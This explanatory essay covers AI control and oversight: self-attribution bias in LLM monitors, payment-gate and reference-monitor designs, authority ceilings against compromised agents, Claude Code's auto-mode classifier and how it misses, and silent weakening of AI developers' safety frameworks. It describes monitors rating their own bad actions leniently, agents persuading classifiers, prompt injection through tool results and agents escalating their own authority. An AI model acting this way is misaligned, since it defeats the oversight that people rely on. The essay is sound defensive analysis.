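*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on a related finding, that models prefer their own answers when they choose between several. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so the researchers compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they reproduced.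 The objection is weaker against Khullar and colleagues, who had the same model rate the same action and changed only where it appeared in the conversation.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so judges had no writing style to recognise. The models did not favour their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But labelling a selection "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

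Relative to their scales, 0.43 points out of seven is about as large as half a point out of ten, so this result need not contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that stated authorship hardly mattered. The effect was smaller when Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, and it reversed for ratings of feasibility.

Hiding who wrote something is a weak safeguard against models favouring their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of that bias.

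The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference in LLM evaluators. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited support for this after controlling for uncertainty.

Field data do not show this leniency either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four AI products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own code. The effects were small, though, and a product can use different models for writing and reviewing. The code may also have differed, and more comments do not necessarily mean a stricter review.

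The results from Khullar and colleagues also vary by task. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher if the essay was presented as their own. Only the bug-fixing task had an objective measure of quality, and the researchers did not test long tasks of the kind agents now perform. A reader of *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, noticed that judges tended to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how much information the ratings carried. The baseline AUROC of 0.99 gives some reassurance about GPT-5's judgements of its own work, but not about every pair of models.

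### A threshold tuned on the wrong examples

Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks an agent's actions, on a fixed set of examples from other models or people, where the bias mostly disappears. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch appeared in its own turn. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but the researchers also had models rate one another's work, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where author and judge were the same. A company could therefore set a threshold using a test the monitor passes, then apply it to the monitor's own actions, which the monitor judges less well.

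Suppose the payments company drops its separate scoring program and has the agent rate the risk of the payments it prepares. The company chooses the cut-off by having the model rate old payments made by staff. Assume that the ratings of good and bad payments form two bell curves of equal width, as far apart as an AUROC of 0.99 implies. A cut-off that stops 95% of the bad payments also stops 5% of the good ones.

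Now suppose the agent rates its own bad payments as less risky, while its ratings of good ones stay the same, and the AUROC falls to 0.89. With the cut-off unchanged, the false-negative rate rises from 5% to 46%. If the company lowers the cut-off until the agent again stops 95% of the bad payments, it will also stop 46% of the good ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation applies a result about code to payments, but any shift that affects bad cases more than good ones has the same consequence. Moving the cut-off would correct a bias that was the same for every payment, but it can't correct this one, because the good and bad payments have become harder to tell apart.

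The agent's ratings can also mislead anyone who wants to change the threshold. If the head of accounts argues for raising it because the agent rated 98% of the held payments safe, the reviewer should ask whether the agent was rating its own work, and in which format. The reviewer could then have a sample rated again in new conversations, or have people check it.

Khullar and colleagues say that the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by copying the action and its history into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Developers may be tempted to skip this step because asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and cheaper. A separate check by the same model can be useful. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested older models that recognised more than 98% of risks when they read a short description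 of the situation, but acted safely only 13% of the time on average as agents in the same situations. When a second call to the same model criticised each proposed action, with the situation restated in general terms, risky actions fell by 55.3%. But a new conversation does not remove mistakes that the model makes as both agent and reviewer, and different models share some of those mistakes.

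## How can a threshold be kept out of an agent's reach?

Computer scientists concluded in the early 1970s that the limits on a program must be kept where the program cannot change them. People with different permissions had begun to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to reach the others' files. Hossain and Mahmud's experiment followed the same principle, using a check inside the settings tool that refused every forbidden change.

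### Reference monitors and two keys

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force, which wanted to handle secret and unclassified information on the same machines. It recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its checks are worthless. Every attempt must pass through it, because any program that skips it becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or they have no grounds for believing that it works. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed all three requirements. Testers had broken through its security several times, it suspended its memory check while working on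 a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to test completely.

For the payments agent, the reference monitor would be a payment gate, a small program that holds the bank login, compares each payment's score with the threshold, and either sends the money or passes the payment to the clerk. The agent can only submit payments to it. In the arrangement described so far, the bank login was part of the agent's execution context, so the company first has to move the login to the gate.

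*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One, separation of privilege, is that a lock should need two keys held by different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Another is that access should be refused unless it has been permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A payment that arrives at the gate without a score should therefore go to the clerk.

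Saltzer and Schroeder also asked how to establish that a user, O'Hara, cannot get at a file. O'Hara may have no access to the file but be able to change the rule on who has access, or the rule on who may change that rule. Likewise, the payments agent may lack permission to edit the threshold but be able to change the list of people who have that permission, so the company has to follow the chain of permissions until it ends with someone outside the accounts department.

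### A ceiling on active authority

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* applies these principles to agents that change while they work, for instance by storing memories, gaining tools or handing tasks to other agents. When a user grants an agent authority, the grant sets a ceiling, B, the set of all effects the agent could ever be allowed to have on the outside world. It also sets a smaller starting set and lists the kinds of change to the agent under which the grant can remain valid.

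Suppose B for the payments agent contains every unreviewed payment of up to $20,000 that goes to a supplier on the approved list and scores below 45. The agent starts with the same authority, but only for scores below 30. Loosening the threshold enlarges the set of payments the agent can make without review, and tightening it shrinks that set.

Whenever someone proposes a new level of active authority, the monitor limits it to what lies inside the ceiling:

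P = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ keeps only what belongs to both sets. If the head of accounts proposes a threshold of 50, the active threshold can be no higher than 45. The system accepts any tightening at once. A proposal that loosens anything requires the evidence the grant specifies, even if it also tightens something else, for example by raising the threshold for one supplier and lowering it for another. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

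If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list of permitted changes, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if that action is well within the ceiling, because the user approved a particular agent and this may no longer be the same one. The paper's examples of such changes include a new model, a new tool, a new subagent, outside text that becomes a lasting instruction, and a weaker approval or logging system. Sometimes only the task changes. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it keeps the same model and tools, but its next action has much larger consequences.

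The paper proves that no such change can take the agent past the ceiling. Its theorem has four assumptions:

- Every effect the theorem covers comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
- The request that the monitor checks includes everything the action will actually do.
- All active authority, including any that the agent passes to other agents, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent does not control the monitor.

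Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor checks when the agent requests action a, and Eff(a) for the effects that a really has. The proof is a chain of sets, each contained in the next:

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The request includes everything the action does, so Eff(a) lies within Req(a). The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) lies within P, and P lies within B by the rule above. Since every action passes through the monitor, every effect lies within B.

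The conclusion holds even if an attacker has corrupted the agent's goals, memory and track record, because the argument doesn't rely on them. It can fail if the paper's assumptions are not met. The paper constructs a case in which the monitor has an outdated record of the agent's tools, applies its rule correctly, and still allows any number of effects outside the ceiling.

The theorem is also narrow in scope. For example, a fraudulent payment of $15,000 to an approved supplier, with a score of 10, falls within the ceiling. The paper offers no general method for choosing the ceiling, B. According to the paper, a high ceiling gives little protection, while a low one repeatedly interrupts useful work. It reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often its rules would suspend an agent for a harmless change.

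### What an agent's own evidence can earn

Without a fixed ceiling, the company might raise the agent's threshold from 30 to 40 after 300 clean payments, to 50 after 300 more, and then end review. If the agent's own conduct can produce all the evidence it needs to advance, the company can't rely on the initial threshold of 30 or on any later one, because the agent can reach the stage where no payments are reviewed.

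The paper proves this with a construction called the escalation closure. The construction starts with the agent's current authority and adds any authority the agent could earn with evidence that its current authority lets it produce. This step repeats with the enlarged set until it adds nothing new. Each step considers evidence the agent could produce through any behaviour open to it, because a compromised agent will not restrict itself to the behaviour the company had in mind.

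A clean record also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a forged invoice written to mislead it, and the ceiling exists for such cases.

The closure stops growing when the next step requires something the agent cannot produce. The paper suggests a signed statement from an outside party, a test the agent cannot run on itself, a person's countersignature, or a date that has to pass. If any threshold above 30 requires an auditor to confirm a sample of payments with the suppliers, the agent cannot get past 30 on its own, however many clean payments it makes. The ceiling still moves only with a new grant, but the person issuing the grant has good reason to ask for the same outside evidence.

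An agent's track record is still useful below the ceiling, where it helps the company avoid giving authority to an agent that handles it badly. If the record is worthless, the worst result is that the threshold rises to 45, a level the company has already accepted. The paper warns that authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because the evidence that justified an increase doesn't disappear. It recommends withdrawing any authority the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the usual exposure but not the maximum, since the agent can earn the authority back.

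### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a separate model, called the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic built this mode because users had been accepting 93% of permission requests, and it suspected that many had stopped reading them. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default.

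The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

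The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check by the classifier, since the user can review the edits later. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project need the classifier's approval. The agent gets the reason for each block and can look for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

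The full system missed nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the miss rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate may not hold today.

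In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human approvers. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 paid testers, who had refused 13.6% of them. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and they stopped six that it let through. Its performance held steady in long sessions, while the testers did worse.

The testers set a low standard, however, because they were approving one routine request after another. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

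Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This was not an experiment, and because auto mode was optional at the time, the two groups of users may have differed in their habits and projects. The harm ratings also came from a model.

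One result in the same post supports human review of thresholds. Users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also pay more attention to a decision that comes up occasionally and covers a lot of work. Threshold changes are also occasional and cover a lot of work, so evidence that people are careless about individual commands may not apply to them.

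Auto mode also restricts who can change the classifier's rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier ignores rules in a project's settings files, because a project from elsewhere could include rules that approve its own commands. It reads rules from the user's personal settings and from employer-managed settings, and developers can't delete the employer's entries. A user can lift a soft block by explicitly asking for a particular action, but no request can lift a hard block. Developers can add their own exceptions to an employer's soft blocks, and the guide warns employers not to treat soft blocks as a firm boundary.

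The code editor Cursor has a similar feature, but its classifier can open files in the workspace. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command that runs a script without knowing what the script contains. This access also means the classifier may read text that an attacker wrote. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so their figures don't show whether the extra context makes the classifier more accurate than Anthropic's.

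### Changing the payments threshold

The following invented procedure combines these designs. Suppose the head of accounts wants to raise the payments threshold from 30 to 40.

The head of accounts files a request stating the old and new values, the reason, and which payments would no longer go to the clerk. The agent can supply figures for the request but can't file one. Since 40 is below the ceiling of 45, the request goes to an internal auditor, whose pay and prospects don't depend on the accounts department. A request for 50 would need a new grant from the company's board.

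The auditor first works out how much evidence the change needs. About 400 payments a month score between 30 and 40. For payments of around $10,000, the auditor would need 6,000 clean cases under the rule of three, which would take 15 months to collect even if every payment in the band counted. For payments of $500 or less, the tolerable harm rate is at least 1%, so 300 clean cases are enough. Half the payments in the band are that small, so the auditor agrees to consider the change only for those.

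Over the past six months, 1,200 payments fitted this description, including the ones that the clerk refused. The auditor takes the list from the gate's log, which the agent cannot edit, compares it with the bank's statements, and picks 300 payments at random. A member of the audit team asks each supplier whether the invoice was genuine, using contact details from the original contract. If all 300 are genuine, the harm rate is probably below 1%. If one is fraudulent, the upper limit on the harm rate rises to about 1.6% and the auditor refuses the request.

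The auditor sees the request, the sampled invoices, the suppliers' answers, and the version numbers of the agent and the scoring program. The auditor doesn't see the agent's explanations and risk ratings, both for Anthropic's reason and because models tend to rate their own actions leniently. The head of accounts may point out relevant facts, which the auditor can check with the suppliers.

The auditor's approval has to apply to the exact request the auditor read. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software from Amazon that handles a similar problem. When a person approves certain files, the software stores a hash of each one, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. Any later edit produces a different code, which cancels the approval. With the same check, the gate in the payments example would reject the request if someone changed $500 to $5,000 after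 the auditor signed.

Eisenach and colleagues built their software on the rule that nobody who can produce an effect may also authorise it. The software keeps an agent's permissions in a record that the agent can't write to. The company can divide its logins the same way.

| Party | What its login allows |
|---|---|
| Agent | Prepare payments and submit them to the gate |
| Payment gate | Read the threshold, send money, add entries to the log |
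| Head of accounts | Request a higher threshold, or lower it immediately |
| Auditor | Approve or refuse a request, read the log |
| System administrator | Maintain the gate, but not change the threshold |
| Board | Issue or replace the ceiling |

Both the head of accounts and the auditor must sign to raise the threshold, following Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation of two keys. The row for the system administrator addresses their question about O'Hara. Someone has to maintain the gate, and if that person could also change the threshold, the two signatures would not protect it.

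The system writes the change to the log before the new value takes effect, as Eisenach and colleagues' software records each action before starting it. The entry contains the details that ClinGuard stores for a new cut-off, such as the sample and the reasons, along with the version numbers and an expiry date. Nobody can alter an old entry, and the auditor keeps a copy outside the accounts department. The copy matters because a clever intruder may be able to erase the traces, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records alone could replace prevention.

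The new threshold expires after six months, or earlier if the company changes the agent's model or the scoring program. It then returns to 30 automatically, so forgetting to renew it leads to extra review. Shajari deals with actions still in progress when a limit tightens. Each version of an agent's authority has a number, and an action approved under an old number needs a new approval before it can take effect. A payment that passed the gate at 40 but hasn't been sent would therefore go through the check again at 30. Shajari tested the method on a trading agent with a simulated broker.

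The company can also work out whether the change saves money. Not reviewing 200 payments a month saves $1,000 a month. If one in 1,000 of them is a fraud, the company loses at most $100 a month, so it gains at least $5,400 over six months. If each call to a supplier costs $10, the sample costs $3,000, which leaves $2,400 before the auditor's time. If the change expired after three months, the company would lose money. If the true fraud rate were close to 1%, fraud could cancel out the savings.

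### What the separation costs

A reviewer who can't read the agent's account of its work loses some useful information. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a computing job by its number. If the user never mentioned the number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Some of this context can come from sources the agent doesn't write. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The auditor's calls to suppliers serve the same purpose.

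Delay is a drawback at both levels. Each month the auditor takes to decide costs the company $1,000 in reviews that may be unnecessary. Auto mode delays every action it reviews, and Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier for users who prefer coverage to speed. Cursor's designers ran their classifier inside the agent's existing connection because a separate request would have slowed every reviewed action.

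The guarantees also assume that every relevant action passes through the check. Auto mode doesn't meet this condition, since it lets whole categories of action skip the check to save time. Its classifier also can't meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the monitor completely, because a language model is far too large. Anthropic can measure how often the classifier fails but can't prove that it works. The payment gate is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it relies on a scoring program that isn't. The limits based on plain facts, such as the amount and the supplier, are therefore more dependable than the limit on the score.

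A threshold that applies to one payment at a time doesn't limit the total either, since a thousand unreviewed payments of $500 add up to $500,000. The ceiling in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* can include a budget for the number of actions, and a company could add a monthly spending limit. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that the main unsolved problems are limits on combined actions and enforcement while the agent runs. They found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards.

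All these designs require someone other than the overseen party to control the gate. A company can arrange this for its agent because it owns the computers, the logins and the bank account. But an AI developer owns the systems that would have to block its own release, and it also writes the safety framework that contains the threshold. Independent control over a developer therefore has to come from people, contracts or the law.

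## What have AI developers done with thresholds they set for themselves?

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, and seven of them have revised theirs at least once. When they materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about three times out of four, and they often left the change out of their own accounts of the revisions. Anthropic has published the most versions and has given reasons for most of its changes. Some of the reasons are good, but Anthropic itself decided whether they justified the changes.

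### Silent revisions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could still be retrieved and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The comparison covers 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a developer says, firmly or tentatively, that it will do something. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu recorded whether the later version kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

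Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn of each change. Developers had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these (30%) and described another 134 (34%) only in general terms, for example by noting that procedural commitments had changed without saying how. A strict reading counts both groups as undisclosed, for a rate of 64%. These figures exclude xAI's four revisions because it published no account of any of them.

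The rates depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section. If three commitments in a section change and the changelog has one vague line about that section, Zhu counts three silent changes on the strict reading. Counting by section gives 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. They also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to 48%. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The usual significance test overstates the evidence for this gap because changes made in the same revision aren't independent, but the gap appears in seven of the eight pairs.

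Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains some of this silence about weakened commitments. People who write a changelog describe the revision by theme and lose track of individual commitments. But that would hide strengthenings as often as weakenings. Zhu finds a better fit in the sociology of organisations that show outsiders a formal structure but behave differently, since such an organisation would advertise what it adds and say little about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer intent, because the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

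A Claude language model first coded all 710 rows. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Other Claude models then repeated some or all of the work, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No other person did any coding. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of the models agreed with Zhu's codes 94% of the time on whether an account pointed to a change, but only 76% when they also had to separate clear mentions from vague ones. The 30% figure is therefore better supported than the 64% figure.

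Of the 392 changes, 165 come from revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The strict rate is 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the other developers combined, so there is no obvious favouritism, but none of the checks used another company's model.

The silent revision rate is based on what an outsider can see. It does not measure whether a change was justified, and it gives equal weight to a dropped promise and a dropped item on a list. There is no comparable figure for other industries. Only 69 of the material changes concerned triggers and thresholds, although most of the others affect how a developer tests, protects or reports on its models.

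Several of the changes removed a number. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to a model that could substantially accelerate progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders could have checked a model's effect against the old figure, but under the new wording Google DeepMind decides what counts as substantial.

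A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked, but readers must still work out which edits matter. Zhu traced one revision that Anthropic published with a redline and found five material changes, all of them marked. The revision's changelog and version history omitted two of the five. Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each material change and its direction. California law already requires a justification, but the strict rate was 60% in the three pairs completed before that law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards.

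### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

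Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements by October 2024, when it made the first major revision to its policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. The new version extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin with confidence.

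Those explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But NASA had also changed its erosion limits to accommodate something that had already happened, and Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The same revision turned one threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, into a checkpoint that triggered more testing rather than stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development, so not all of the changes loosened the policy.

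The March 2025 revision shows how readers can miss a loosening. Anthropic's update page describes the changes as minor and mentions a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy lists a change that the update page leaves out. Anthropic dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

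On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level designed for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

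Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, so defending against them would hardly change the risk. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic published it with a redline showing the changes. But outsiders could not learn whether Anthropic would have met the standard under the old wording. A reviewer with no stake in the release could have asked Anthropic this before approving the change.

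### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of Anthropic's policy. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection of Anthropic's models against theft by well-resourced states to the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also dropped the implied pause. In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

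Williams and Freund list further changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the loosening affected future models. It replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. A model would have reached the lower of the two, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

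Anthropic removed this threshold just as it was becoming hard to stay below. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that ruling out that it had was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic is no longer obliged to show that the risk is acceptable, though the practical loss may be small, because it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and the new Risk Reports continue that work.

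Anthropic has reworded the AI research threshold repeatedly, as its changelogs show.

| Version | Date | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
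| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same doubling, which AI's contribution cannot satisfy if overall progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold. A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

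The April and July rewordings each settled an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. Researchers who become twice as productive may still have to wait for computers, so progress may not double. Anthropic presented the April wording as what it had meant all along. Under the July wording, AI could greatly speed up progress without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress by a similar amount. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, which steady progress doesn't suggest. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

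Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new AI research threshold among the changes since the previous report, along with a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the current policy, a model meets the weapons threshold if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The changelog's only explanation is that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare the old and new texts to learn whether the revision loosened or tightened the threshold.

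In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the announcement in an amendment to the company's stock market prospectus, but no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations of future models, which the policy permits, and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

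In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When a measurement is this close to a threshold, small changes in the threshold's wording can decide whether it counts as crossed.

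### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and defended it on the day it appeared. He had a stake in it, but he was also criticising his own earlier work, since he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes three arguments that bear on who should set thresholds.

Karnofsky argues that a threshold with burdensome consequences distorts the judgement of whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached the higher levels would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

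Suppose that admitting a threshold has been crossed would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, and that wrongly denying it would eventually cost $1.25 billion. A developer that considers only its own finances will admit the crossing once it is more than 80% sure of it. If admitting it costs only $50 million, the developer will do so once it is more than 4% sure. Lowering the cost of admitting a crossing should therefore lead developers to do so earlier and more honestly.

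Anthropic's behaviour since the rewrite is consistent with this. Nine months after dropping the implied pause, it declared a threshold met based on a forecast. The blogger thezvi, who had doubted the Risk Reports, conceded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was a mistake and that Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. However, nobody knows what Anthropic would have declared under the old policy, and a declaration gives less protection when it requires less action.

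The argument also supports having someone other than the company decide whether it has crossed a threshold. The company has a reason to deny a crossing because it bears the consequences. A judge who doesn't bear them would lack that reason, so the consequences could remain severe.

Karnofsky's argument against one developer pausing alone applies no matter who the judge is. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem in which one careful developer pauses, the others continue, and the least careful set the pace. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

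The formula for imperfect review, c / (dL), applies here, with d as the share of the harm that a pause prevents. If five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk, a pause by one of them prevents at most a fifth of the expected harm, so the risk must be at least five times higher to justify it. If the pause would give the lead to less careful rivals, d could be negative, and no level of risk would justify pausing alone. The conclusion depends heavily on d, and the developer estimating d is the one that would lose by pausing.

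Karnofsky adds that evidence of danger may never be clear enough to persuade others of the need for a pause. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time and thinks that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

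His remaining argument is that developers wrote the first frameworks before they knew which dangers would matter or which safeguards were feasible. He thinks the old policy steered effort towards particular measures against model theft, possibly at the expense of ordinary security. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. He also writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat revision as dishonourable. If developers can never loosen a commitment, they have a reason to promise very little.

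These are good reasons to allow changes, but they don't settle who should approve those changes. An interested party is badly placed to tell good reasons from bad ones, and Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed itself to pause. The policy had contained an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

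Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they were less worried than others because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep, and they value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". One easy improvement they suggest is to require the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a given capability level.

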